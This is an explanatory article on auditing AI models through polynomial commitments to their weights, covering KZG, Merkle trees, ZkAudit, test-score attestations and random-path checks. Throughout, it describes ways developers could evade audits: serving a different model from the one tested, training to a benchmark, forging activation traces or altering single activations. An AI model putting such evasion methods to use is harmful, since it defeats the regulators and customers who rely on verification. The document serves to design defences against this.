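# Auditing frontier AI models through polynomial commitments to their weights

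## How a model's weights are turned into a polynomial and committed to

A neural network, such as a large language model, computes its outputs using its weights, a long list of numbers that the developer sets by training. Large models have billions of weights, and most leading developers keep theirs secret. An outside auditor working for a regulator, a customer or a research institute may want assurance that a model is the same one that passed an earlier test, but has to rely on the developer's word.

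Handing over the weights would solve this, but developers have reasons to refuse. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) lists several: weights are valuable property, disclosing them makes some attacks on the model easier, and they can leak information about the training data. For example, a hospital that disclosed the weights of a model that predicts patients' risk levels might reveal health records and break American privacy law.

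A cryptographic commitment lets a developer publish a short string computed from a model's weights while keeping the weights private. The commitment is *binding* if the developer cannot later present different weights as the ones used to compute the string, and *hiding* if the string does not reveal the weights. With a *polynomial commitment*, the developer first writes the weights as a polynomial and can later prove its value at any chosen point without releasing the rest of it.

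A commitment fixes the numbers that the developer's later statements are about. It proves very little on its own, because a developer could commit to a list of random numbers and the string would look no different. The later statements often come as *zero-knowledge proofs*, which are short proofs that a computation is correct and reveal nothing beyond the stated result. The developer is then the *prover* and the auditor is the *verifier*. For example, the developer might prove that small changes to a certain input never change the model's answer.

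*Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) points out that because the model is hidden in such a proof, the verifier does not know which model the prover used. A developer could run the proof on a well-behaved model and sell another. *Commit-and-prove* systems prevent this by requiring the prover to show that it knows weights that both satisfy the claim and match the published commitment.

### From weights to integers

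Neural networks use floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation, but the cryptography works in a *finite field*, which consists of the integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with every sum and product reduced modulo p. For example, modulo 97, 60 + 50 is 13, and −3 is the same number as 94. Division also works, because every number except 0 has an inverse. Real systems use primes of around 255 bits.

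*Quantisation* converts the real-valued weights to integers. Zhong and colleagues multiply each weight by a scaling factor and round the result to an integer, and the weights in one matrix typically share a factor. With a factor of 10, the weights 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 become 3, 5 and 2. The weights 0.304, 0.498 and 0.2 give the same integers, so the commitment fixes the rounded copy exactly but the original weights only to within rounding error. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about training, uses an integer copy because floating-point arithmetic takes a lot of computation to express in a proof. The alternative is to treat the stored bits of each weight as an integer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) commits to the raw bit strings that the provider deploys, along with their scales and the rules for reading them.

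The order of the list also matters, because 5, 3, 2 is a different model from 3, 5, 2. A language model's weights are stored in many matrices, several to a layer, so a developer has to fix a layout along with the numbers. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) commits to reward models, which score the answers of other language models. It derives an identifier for each committed block of weights from the block's layer, role, shape and quantisation, and fixes the scaling factors with a separate configuration identifier.

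### Three encodings

The most direct way to make a polynomial out of a list is to use the weights as coefficients. The list 3, 5, 2 becomes

f(X) = 3 + 5X + 2X².

An *opening* is a claimed value of the committed polynomial at one point, with a short proof that the value is right. For example, opening f at 4 gives 3 + 20 + 32 = 55. The value at a point z is w₀ + w₁z + w₂z² + …, so it combines all the weights, except at z = 0, where it equals the first weight, w₀. To show any other single weight when the weights are the polynomial's coefficients, the developer needs an additional proof about those coefficients.

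A second encoding makes the weights the polynomial's *values* at agreed points. Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg described this in *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* (2010), the paper that introduced polynomial commitments: one gives each item in a list its own index and finds the polynomial of lowest degree that passes through them all. The usual indices are roots of unity, numbers whose n-th power is 1, because a fast Fourier transform then converts quickly between values and coefficients. Modulo 97 the cube roots of 1 are 1, 35 and 61. The polynomial that takes the values 3, 5 and 2 at those points is

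h(X) = 68 + 29X + 3X².

Opening h at 35 gives 5, the second weight in the list. This is called a *weight opening*. At a point outside the agreed set, the value is again a mixture of the weights. For example, h(4) = 38.

The third encoding uses several variables. A polynomial is *multilinear*, in the definition that *zkComposer* (2026) gives, if no variable appears in it with a power above one. To encode a list of 2ⁿ weights, one labels each position with n bits and takes the only multilinear polynomial that gives the right weight at each label. Eight billion weights need 33 variables. The toy list needs two, after one pads it with a zero to reach four entries:

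m(X₁, X₂) = 3 + 2X₁ − X₂ − 4X₁X₂.

At (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), this polynomial takes the values 3, 5, 2 and 0. At (4, 7) it is −108, or 86 modulo 97, which depends on all three weights. Many recent proof systems for neural networks use this form because it suits *sumcheck*, an interactive protocol that reduces a claim about a large sum, such as those in matrix multiplication, to a claim about one random evaluation.

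| Encoding | Polynomial for 3, 5, 2 (modulo 97) | Value at a general point | Where an opening shows the second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 3 + 5X + 2X² | 55 at 4 | No fixed point |
| Values at 1, 35, 61 | 68 + 29X + 3X² | 38 at 4 | 35 |
| Multilinear | 3 + 2X₁ − X₂ − 4X₁X₂ | 86 at (4, 7) | (1, 0) |

An auditor has to know which encoding the developer used, because the same request can return different things under different encodings. "Open at 35" returns the weight 5 from the value form and the mixture 9 from the coefficient form. If the verifier picks the point at random from the whole field, the result is called a *random evaluation*. The field is so large that the verifier will practically never pick one of the special points, so a random evaluation is a mixture under all three encodings.

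### KZG step by step

The construction in the 2010 paper is called KZG, after its authors' initials. It uses points on an elliptic curve, where [x] denotes the number x times a fixed starting point. Anyone can compute [x] from x, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover x from [x]. Anyone can also add bracketed numbers, since [x] + [y] = [x + y], and multiply one by a known number. Multiplying two bracketed numbers together is harder, but a *pairing*, written e, allows it once. The value e([a], [b]) depends only on the product ab, so a verifier can check whether two products are equal without seeing any of the factors.

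*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) describes a system that turns neural networks into zero-knowledge proofs. It sets out the scheme's four steps in modern notation.

1. **Setup.** One or more parties pick a random secret number τ, publish [1], [τ], [τ²] and so on up to some maximum power, and destroy τ. The published list is the *structured reference string*, and its length caps the degree of any polynomial that a developer can commit to.
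2. **Commit.** The developer computes C = [f(τ)]. This does not require knowing τ, because w₀[1] + w₁[τ] + w₂[τ²] + … adds up to the same thing.
3. **Open.** For a point z, the developer states y = f(z), divides to get the quotient q(X) = (f(X) − y)/(X − z), and sends the proof π = [q(τ)].
4. **Check.** The verifier accepts if e(π, [τ − z]) = e(C − [y], [1]).

The scheme relies on the fact that X − z divides f(X) − y without remainder exactly when f(z) = y. In the toy example, f(X) − 55 = 2X² + 5X − 52 = (X − 4)(13 + 2X), so the quotient is 13 + 2X. The pairing check tests this identity at one point, τ, which neither side knows.

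If τ were 10, the commitment would contain f(10) = 253, which is 59 modulo 97, and the proof would contain 13 + 20 = 33. The left side of the check would be 33 × (10 − 4) = 198, which is 4 modulo 97, and the right side would be 59 − 55, also 4. If the developer instead claimed that f(4) = 56, the division would leave a remainder, so there would be no quotient polynomial to put into the brackets. The number 49 would still pass the check, since 49 × 6 and 59 − 56 are both 3 modulo 97, but the developer could only find it by knowing τ, which is why destroying τ matters.

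The commitment and the proof are one curve point each, 48 bytes on the widely used curve BLS12-381, however long the list is. The public parameters, however, grow with the list. A single polynomial with eight billion coefficients would need eight billion published powers of τ, roughly 384 gigabytes. Chen and colleagues avoid this by making separate KZG commitments for each tensor, one of the arrays of numbers in which a network stores its weights and intermediate results. The developer also has to commit to the weights only once. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a system that proves randomly chosen parts of a language model's computation, the provider commits to the weights at registration and reuses those commitments for every later request.

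Many small commitments would mean many openings, and KZG has two ways to combine them. Kate and colleagues showed how to open one polynomial at several points with a single proof. The developer finds the low-degree polynomial r(X) that passes through the claimed values, subtracts it from f(X), and divides by the product of the factors X − z, one for each point z. For the values 3 at the point 0 and 55 at the point 4, r(X) is 3 + 13X and the quotient is the constant 2. The other method opens many polynomials at one shared point. After the developer has stated all the values, the verifier sends a random number γ, and the developer proves one opening of the combination f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …. If any stated value were false, the combined value would almost certainly be wrong too.

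KZG in this form handles polynomials in one variable, so systems that use the multilinear encoding need an extra step. Liao and colleagues use a method named Gemini, which folds the list in half once for each variable. For the padded list 3, 5, 2, 0 and the point (4, 7), the first fold multiplies the entries in even positions (3 and 2, counting from zero) by 1 − 4 and those in odd positions (5 and 0) by 4, then adds the products in pairs to get 11 and −6. The second fold uses 7 in the same way and gives (1 − 7) × 11 + 7 × (−6) = −108, the value of m(4, 7) from before. The developer commits to each shorter list, using its entries as polynomial coefficients. The verifier can then check every fold through ordinary KZG openings at a random point, its negative and its square.

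### What the openings guarantee

Kate and colleagues define two kinds of binding. *Polynomial binding* means that nobody can feasibly produce one commitment and two different polynomials that both match it. *Evaluation binding* means that nobody can feasibly open one commitment at the same point to two different values that both pass the check. An auditor who sees openings but never the whole polynomial relies on evaluation binding. After publishing C, the developer can get at most one answer past the check at each point.

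Both guarantees depend on the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption, which states that someone who sees [1], [τ], [τ²] and the rest cannot feasibly find any number c together with [1/(τ + c)]. Evaluation binding follows from this assumption. If a cheat had proofs π and π′ for two different values y and y′ at the same point z, both would pass the check against the same C. Subtracting one equation from the other would then show that (π − π′)/(y′ − y) equals [1/(τ − z)], which the assumption rules out with c = −z. In the toy example, the proofs for 55 and 56 contained 33 and 49. Their difference is −16, or 81 modulo 97, which is the inverse of τ − z = 6 because 81 × 6 = 486 is 1 modulo 97.

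An audit needs more than evaluation binding, which deals with one point at a time and does not establish that a single polynomial lies behind all the answers, or that the developer knows it. The commitment doesn't establish this either, because it is a point on a curve, and every such point equals [f(τ)] for an enormous number of different polynomials f. Cryptographers prove both with an *extractor*, a procedure used only inside the security proof that recovers the full polynomial from any prover who keeps passing the checks. If an extractor exists, passing the checks amounts to knowing the polynomial.

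For years, an extractor for KZG needed a further assumption, usually the *algebraic group model*. Under this model, anyone who outputs a curve point can also say how they built it from the points they had received. A KZG committer has received [1], [τ], [τ²] and so on, so they can say how they built C by giving a multiplier for each power of τ. These multipliers are the polynomial's coefficients. *Folding Custom Gates with Verifier Input* (2024) states that, in the algebraic group model, an extractor has access to the polynomial behind any KZG commitment the prover sends, except with negligible probability.

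The model is an idealisation, and real attackers are not bound by its restrictions. Cryptographers have built contrived schemes that are secure in such a model but insecure with every actual group. Lipmaa, Parisella and Siim (2024) therefore gave a proof that does not use the model. It relies instead on a new assumption called ARSDH, which is related to strong Diffie–Hellman. The assumption is *falsifiable*, meaning that a concrete attack could refute it in a test that anyone can check.

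Their follow-up paper the same year, *On Knowledge-Soundness of Plonk in ROM from Falsifiable Assumptions*, explains how the extractor works. It runs the prover, rewinds it to just after the commitment, and queries it again at a new random point, repeating until it has n + 1 accepted openings at different points. These are enough to reconstruct a polynomial of degree at most n. The rewinding is used in the security proof to justify the conclusion that a developer who can reliably answer at unpredictable points knows a complete list of weights; auditors don't perform it. The paper extends the result to batches of polynomials opened at one shared point. *Bolzano* (2026), a set of case studies in mathematical research with language models, covers the harder case of many polynomials at many points. The human researchers had designed a variant of the batch proof without a rigorous security argument,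 and their work with the model produced one.

I doubt the difference between these models would worry an auditor much, but it affects how much must be assumed to support a claim of "knowledge".

### What the commitment hides

Basic KZG hides a polynomial only in a limited sense. Kate and colleagues define hiding for a polynomial chosen at random: someone who has the commitment, and openings at no more points than the polynomial's degree, cannot work out the value at any other point. Trained weights are not random, so this guarantee does not cover them. The basic commitment also adds no randomness, so the same weights always give the same C, and anyone who holds a candidate copy can compute its commitment and compare. An auditor can do this with a *reference copy*, a second set of weights to compare against. The comparison could also expose a developer who has built a product on a freely downloadable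 model without disclosing it.

The 2010 paper gives two remedies. The first, which takes less computation, adds a single random number to the list, so an outsider can no longer confirm a guess by recomputing C. The second adds a random polynomial r and another starting point on the curve, unrelated to the original one. The commitment becomes the sum of [f(τ)] and the corresponding term for r(τ). This sum hides f even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, but binding still depends on the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption.

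Neither remedy hides the values the developer opens. In the version with the random polynomial, an opening at z consists of f(z), r(z) and the proof, so the verifier still learns f(z). To keep f(z) private as well, the developer has to mask it or place the opening inside a zero-knowledge proof.

### File hashes and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function is a simpler way to commit to the same weights. It turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. It needs no secret setup or elliptic curves. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes fairness-certification schemes in which a regulator signs a hash-based commitment to a model, so that clients can verify that their predictions came from the certified model.

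A plain hash doesn't work when the developer wants to show less than the whole file because, as Kate and colleagues point out, opening the hash requires revealing everything. The hash also depends on the file format, so the same weights saved in two formats give two unrelated strings.

A *Merkle tree* is more flexible. The developer hashes each weight, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root remains. To prove the value of one weight, the developer reveals it along with the neighbouring hash at each level up to the root. For eight billion weights, that takes 33 hashes, or about a kilobyte, whereas a KZG proof is one curve point. A kilobyte is still manageable, but quantising weights to eight bits creates a more practical problem. Each weight then has only 256 possible values, so anyone can recover a neighbouring weight from its hash by trying them all, unless the developer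 adds a random salt to each leaf before hashing.

File hashes and Merkle trees lack the algebraic structure of KZG commitments. Suppose that further training changes the toy weights from 3, 5, 2 to 3, 5, 4. Using only the two published strings, an auditor can subtract the old KZG commitment from the new one to get [2τ²], a valid commitment to the list of changes 0, 0, 2. From two file hashes or two Merkle roots, the auditor can learn only that something changed. A Merkle tree also has no counterpart to a random evaluation, because each opening concerns one leaf rather than combining them all.

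The lack of algebra also makes hashes awkward inside zero-knowledge proofs. To tie a proof to a file hash in the straightforward way, the developer has to prove every step of the hashing, over every weight, in addition to the computation the proof is about. *Holding Secrets Accountable* measures a related overhead in audits where several parties compute jointly on data that none of them may see. Its method of checking inputs against short commitments was up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives tested. These included one based on hashing and one based on commitments that can be added together, so algebra alone does not guarantee speed.

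A commitment can use both hashes and polynomials. Song's system treats blocks of weights as values of polynomials, evaluates those polynomials at extra points (a Reed–Solomon code, used in error correction), and puts the resulting columns into a hash tree. The extra points spread any change in the weights over many columns, so checking a small random sample of columns is likely to detect it. The encoded weights stay the same from one opening to the next, so each column shown in public reveals a little more, and enough of them would reveal the weights. Song therefore opens the columns inside a zero-knowledge proof, where the verifier never sees them.

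## The case for auditing through commitments and proofs

Proponents of commitments and zero-knowledge proofs argue that these tools can satisfy both an auditor who wants to see inside a model and a developer who wants to keep it secret. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) outlines a scheme in which a provider publishes a commitment to its model's parameters and attaches a proof to every answer.

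*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) makes this case partly through the example of a copyright holder who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her work. The company could release its data, final weights and random seed so that anyone could repeat the training, but this would reveal both its data and its model. The two sides could instead use multi-party computation, in which several parties compute jointly on inputs that each keeps private, but versions that withstand cheating require a lot of communication. The team roughly estimates that training an eight-layer image network this way could require transferring up to five petabytes of data, at a cost of about $450,000.

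They could also bring in a third party, who would have to see the trade secrets, understand model training in depth and protect the material from theft. Often there is nobody both sides trust to do this. Even a trusted auditor may not be enough, as Lycklama and colleagues point out in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, because a company can give the auditor a different model or different data from the ones it really used. Without commitments, the auditor would have to watch all of training and deployment to rule this out.

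A proof tied to a commitment lets an auditor verify a result about the weights a company committed to, without the weights leaving the company. The auditor and the company can agree on a property to test, and the proof reveals only whether the model has it.

Proponents also value that anyone can check the result later. In a *non-interactive* proof, a hash function supplies the random choices that a verifier would otherwise make, so the developer can produce the proof alone and publish it as a file. A customer, a court or a foreign regulator can run the same check years later without asking anyone's permission. The commitment can also support audits that nobody foresaw when the developer published it. Lycklama and colleagues consider such audits essential, because tests before release cover only known problems and people often recognise a bad prediction long after the model made it.

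### An audit step by step

Suppose a lender's model has the toy weights 3, 5 and 2. It multiplies each of three numbers describing an applicant by the corresponding weight, adds the products and approves the loan if the total is at least 20. An audit of the kind proponents describe would go as follows.

1. **Commit.** The lender publishes a commitment to the list 3, 5, 2.
2. **Receive the audit function.** The auditor sends a function F, which is a program that takes the weights as input and returns whatever the auditor wants to know. Here, F runs the model on four test applicants and counts the correct decisions.
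3. **Run it.** The applicants are (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 0), (4, 0, 1) and (0, 4, 1), and their totals are 19, 21, 14 and 22. The right decision was to approve everyone except the first. The model also rejects the third, so it gets three out of four.
4. **Prove the result.** The lender writes F as a set of equations and proves that it knows weights for which the equations give three out of four.
5. **Tie the proof to the commitment.** The proof includes one more condition, which is that these weights match the published commitment.

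Without the last step, the lender could prove a perfect score with the weights 5, 5, 0, which get all four applicants right, and keep using 3, 5, 2 for its customers. The order of the first two steps matters too. In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor picks the test material only after the developer has committed, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test.

To carry out step 4, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues lay out the computation as a grid of numbers in a finite field. Each constraint on the grid requires two cells to be equal, the cells in a row to satisfy a polynomial equation, or some cells to appear in a table of allowed values. For the first applicant, a row might hold the three facts, the three weights and the total, and an equation would force the total to equal the sum of each fact times its weight.

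A finite field has no natural order, so the lender needs a table to compare the total with 20. Modulo 97, for example, 19 − 20 is 96, which looks like a large positive number. If the table contains the numbers from 0 to 47, the lender can justify an approval by showing that the total minus 20 is in the table, and a rejection by showing that 19 minus the total is in the table. The lender then encodes the grid as polynomials, commits to them and opens them to show that the constraints hold. The proof consists of these commitments and openings, so it can use a scheme such as KZG even when the public commitment to the weights uses a different kind of scheme.

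This procedure does not stop an auditor from asking for too much information. If F returned the first weight, the lender could produce a valid proof and still reveal that weight. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that a provider may refuse to take part in such an audit, so in practice the auditor and provider would have to negotiate over F.

### ZkAudit

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built a system of this kind, called ZkAudit, which also covers how the developer trained the model. In its first phase, ZkAudit-T, the developer commits to each training example and uses a public source of randomness to order the examples. The random order prevents the developer from arranging them to undetectably change the model's behaviour on particular inputs. The developer then starts from random weights or a public model and trains by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after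 each batch, and proves that it made each adjustment correctly. The phase ends with a commitment to the final weights.

In the second phase, ZkAudit-I, a user sends an audit function, which can use the training data as well as the weights. The developer publishes the output with a proof. To show that the weights are the ones from the first phase, the developer hashes them again inside the proof, and the hash must match the published one. Later systems such as *Artemis* avoid this hashing by using a polynomial commitment.

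The team tested ZkAudit on MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier designed for phones, and on a small recommender model trained on about 900,000 film ratings. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds for the full-size MobileNet, depending on the numerical precision. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds, and the proof was 9 kilobytes.

Much of the work on ZkAudit went into making integer arithmetic precise enough for training. Earlier systems rounded every division down, but ZkAudit rounds to the nearest integer. To prove that b is a/c rounded this way, it requires 2a + c = 2cb + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c. For example, 19/10 rounds to 2 because 38 + 10 = 40 + 8. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, rounding to the nearest integer raised the accuracy of three MobileNet models by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points. Across three smaller image datasets,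 training in ZkAudit's arithmetic lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points compared with ordinary floating-point training.

The team then priced several audits, using the rental cost of the computers:

- A censorship audit checks whether a recommender ranks an item lower than it should. It cost $0.42 to estimate the item's rank to within five percentage points and $10.59 to within one.
- A copyright audit proves that every training image is dissimilar to the copyright holder's. It cost $108 for a dataset of 1,020 flower photographs, or about 10 cents an image. An audit of demographic disparities cost the same.
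- A counterfactual audit trains the recommender twice, with different inputs or settings, to measure how its recommendations change. It cost $8,456.

The censorship audit takes little computation because it relies on sampling. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) random comparisons are enough to estimate a share to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ at 10%, this gives 600 comparisons for an error of at most five percentage points and 14,979 for at most one point. The team used these sample sizes, and the actual errors were 1.1 and 0.1 points.

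Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with the $13 million that an average company in the S&P 500 index pays for a financial audit. The comparison favors ZkAudit, since a small film recommender is much simpler to audit than a large company, but it still shows that these audits were affordable for models of this size in 2024.

ZkAudit has gaps that matter for larger models. It hides the weights but reveals the architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations), because the verifier has to know which computation the proof is about. Many leading developers treat their architectures as secret too. ZkAudit also doesn't protect against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training set, because the proof establishes only that the training was done correctly on that data. And when training starts from a public model, the proof covers only the later training,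 so a copyright holder would learn nothing about the images behind the starting weights.

### Attesting to a test score

ZkAudit starts with how a developer trained its model, while *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) starts with the test scores that developers announce. Outsiders usually have to take these scores on trust. The paper proposes a *verifiable evaluation attestation*, a package of proofs that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated result on a chosen dataset.

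Another concern is that a company could fine-tune a model to make it safer, publish the safety results, and then serve the version without the fine-tuning because it performs better. Volkswagen did something similar with cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them than on the road.

To make an attestation, the developer first exports the model to ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. The ezkl toolkit then converts each operation into constraints and produces a large key that the developer uses to make proofs and a small key that anyone can use to check them. The developer runs the model normally on the test data, then proves each output. Every proof includes a hash of the weights, so a reader can confirm that all the outputs came from the same model.

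The developer can publish the individual proofs and let readers calculate the score. Readers can see every output and look for problems that the overall score hides, such as a face-recognition system that works better on white men than on other people. But a competitor could also use the outputs to train a copy of the model. To prevent this, the developer can instead publish one further proof that checks all the others and reveals only the score. This takes more computation, and somebody has to audit the code that calculates the score.

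South and colleagues tried the system on a range of small models:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 715 KB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of sequence model) | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| nanoGPT (a small language model) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 GB |
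| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |

Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters. nanoGPT has about a quarter as many parameters as the image generator, but proving one of its outputs took almost 20 times as long, at 46 minutes for a single token (a word or part of a word). A 100-token answer would take 77 hours to prove on one machine, although a developer could prove the tokens in parallel. Memory was an even tighter limit, because the machine has to hold the proving key.

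Few users would wait that long for an answer, so South and colleagues suggest "predict, then prove". The developer returns the answer immediately and records the input, the output and the weight hash. It makes the proof afterwards, or only if someone asks for it.

This lets a user who has received the output y for the input x later challenge the developer to prove that the attested model gives y on x. If the developer can't, it has failed the challenge. Users can challenge at random or when an answer looks suspicious, and the developer can't predict which answers it will have to defend. For example, if a developer secretly used a cheaper model for a tenth of its answers, and those answers differed from the attested model's, 20 random challenges would expose it 88% of the time. Challenges are expensive, so South and colleagues propose that users pay for them and receive a reward when the developer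 fails.

A proof made afterwards shows that the developer has a model with the right hash that can produce y from x, but not that this model produced y at the time. A developer that had used a substitute model would still pass if both models give the same answer. This hardly matters for a long essay, because two models are very unlikely to write the same one, but it makes individual challenges weak for systems that only answer yes or no. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, and the proof works with rounded numbers, so the challenge needs a rule for deciding when two outputs match.

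South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is only as useful as the test behind it. A developer could train a model to do well on a known benchmark, serve that model and pass every check, even if the model was bad at everything else. It helps if the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the questions, provided the questions are new.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) favours a similar division of labour. The paper introduces *ZKMLOps*, a framework for producing such proofs as part of routine software audits. It argues that full zero-knowledge proofs are the right tool for audits on demand, where methods that need less computation cannot match their combination of secrecy and integrity. In its account, the proofs are evidence about well-defined computations, and a human auditor still decides whether the company has complied with the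 law.

ZkAudit and the attestation system are early work, and neither handled a model close to the size of a leading language model. Researchers have since worked with far larger ones. *zkLLMPoT* timed proofs for the main operations of models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that FlashProve, a prototype the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026, proves answers from a model with 400 billion parameters. That is 1.6 million times as many as nanoGPT had in the 2024 tests.

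### What proponents hope to prove

The same basic design can support many kinds of statement. Proponents hope that developers will be able to prove claims such as these:

- The model in use today has the same weights as the one that an evaluator tested in March.
- The committed model produced this answer to this question.
- The committed model answered 870 of these 1,000 test questions correctly.
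- The new version of the model differs from the old one only in the ways that the developer has declared.
- The committed weights came from training on the committed data, by the procedure that the developer described.

Claims about training can include rules that the developer had to follow during training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of Confidential-PROFITT, which lets a developer keep a decision tree and its training data private while proving that it trained the tree under a fairness constraint. Decision trees are much simpler than neural networks.

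### Rules on which models may run

Some proponents want to use these proofs to enforce public rules as well as to settle disputes between companies and customers. In May 2026, over 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without free access to weights or data centres. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by FAR.AI, a research organisation that co-hosted the meeting, reports particular interest in proving which version of a model is running, partly because this looked feasible with current methods and had commercial uses. An auditor could tell whether a model was the one evaluators had tested or a modified version to which the results no longer applied. The same proofs could also show developers that an insider had tampered with a model.

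A regulator could keep a list of commitments to approved models and require providers to attach a proof to each answer, or to a random sample of answers, showing that it came from a model on the list. The regulator would never need to hold the weights, so it would be a less attractive target for thieves. Constantin mentions a use of this kind for FlashProve, in which regulators check that a provider's chips are serving approved models.

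The more ambitious hope is that proofs could help AI companies agree to slow development. FAR.AI's summary notes that leaders at several companies have said they would prefer to slow down together, but that none wants to do so alone. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development and proposing a plan to regulate the industry. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Such an agreement would be easier to reach if each company could show the others that it was complying without revealing its technology. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could be one of the tools for verifying compliance with "AI pacing requirements".

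In his objection to Amodei's essay, Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Publicly checkable proofs partly address this concern, because outsiders would no longer depend on the companies' own reports. However, the proofs don't settle who writes the rules or who chooses which models to approve.

Rules on the pace of AI development are also harder to verify than rules on which model answers the public. A proof can show that a company ran a particular computation, but a promise to slow down is mostly a promise not to run certain computations. A company could prove how it computed every answer it gives customers and still train a larger model on chips it never disclosed. To catch this, a regulator would need to know how many chips the company has and what each was running.

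## The case for re-running samples, attested hardware or direct access instead

The main drawbacks of zero-knowledge audits are that the proofs take a lot of computation to make and that each one covers only what the auditor thought to check. Some researchers would reduce the computation by checking random samples of a model's work or by relying on secure hardware. Others argue that auditors need to explore the model themselves.

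### Re-running random samples

A company that secretly swaps in a cheaper model saves little unless it does so often, and if it does, random checks like the challenges South and colleagues propose will soon catch it. If the fine is large enough, cheating is unprofitable even when each check has only a modest chance of detecting a swap. On this view, proving every multiplication behind every answer provides more assurance than most customers need.

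*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol built on this idea. The developer first publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the model's weights. When the model answers a query, the provider builds a second Merkle tree over the *trace*, the list of all the *activations*, which are the numbers that the network's neurons produce on the way to the answer. The provider sends the root of this tree along with the answer. The verifier chooses what to check only after receiving both.

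The verifier picks one neuron in the output layer at random. The provider opens its activation, the activations of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights on those connections. For example, if the lender's model from the previous section were one neuron in a larger network, the provider might open the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the weights 3, 5 and 2, and the result 19. The verifier would confirm that 3 + 10 + 6 = 19, then pick one of the three inputs at random and check it the same way. The verifier repeats this back to the first layer, where it already knows the correct values because they come from the query.

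The team first considered checking single neurons anywhere in the network. But two models often have similar activations in the early layers and differ mainly in the later ones, so a random check could easily miss the difference. A path from output to input always passes through the later layers.

A single path covers a tiny part of the computation, so the verifier needs another reason to trust the rest. Anchuri and colleagues assume *trace separation*, which means that if two models give clearly different outputs for the same input, their activations (their traces) also differ widely. They show that the chance of missing a substituted model is at most the sum of two error rates: how often models with different outputs have traces that are too similar, and how often the path check misses traces that differ. No one has proved that either rate is small for real networks, so the team estimated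 both by experiment.

One experiment used two image classifiers, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. The team ran both on pictures of dogs and checked the second model's activations against the first model's weights. An honest trace would give a discrepancy of zero, apart from rounding. Across 176,100 random paths, the average discrepancy along a path was never below 0.070. Another experiment compared the language model Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights differ by about 5%. On 25 short texts, the average discrepancy rose from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

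A more determined cheat could run a substitute model and then forge a trace that fits the committed weights. The team tried this for Llama-2-7B using gradient descent, and none of about 3.5 million paths had a discrepancy below 0.373. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the attacks the team thought of.

The protocol is much weaker against a provider who makes one small change. If the provider alters a single activation in a layer of 4,096 neurons and computes everything after it honestly, a random path has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through the altered neuron. Checking more paths improves the chance of detection but makes the proof longer. Anchuri and colleagues say that protection against arbitrary cheating remains an open problem for language models, where a cheat can alter the output in subtle ways.

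In return for the weaker guarantee, the protocol is extremely fast. The team compared it on Llama-2-7B with zkLLM, a system that proves a language model's whole computation in zero knowledge:

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to commit or prove | 5.8 milliseconds | 388.3 seconds |
| Size of proof | about 3.4 MB | 183 KB |
| Time to check | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |

The team ran both systems on the same computer but took zkLLM's proof size from its original paper. Committing to the trace takes 5.8 milliseconds, and opening an entry adds only microseconds. This prover is about 67,000 times faster than zkLLM's, but it proves something different. A zkLLM proof covers every step of the computation and hides the weights, whereas the random-path proof covers one path and reveals the weights along it to the verifier. Those weights account for about half of the proof's 3.4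 MB.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version that uses two competing servers and assumes at least one is honest. If the servers disagree about an answer, a referee repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation until a single step remains, then recalculates that step. A computation of a billion steps would take about 30 rounds. This protects against any kind of cheating, but a developer who keeps its weights secret is unlikely to give a competitor a copy to run.

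### CommitLLM

*CommitLLM*, a four-step protocol from 2026, checks far more of the computation than a single path. The software company LambdaClass developed it with researchers at the University of Buenos Aires's Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems.

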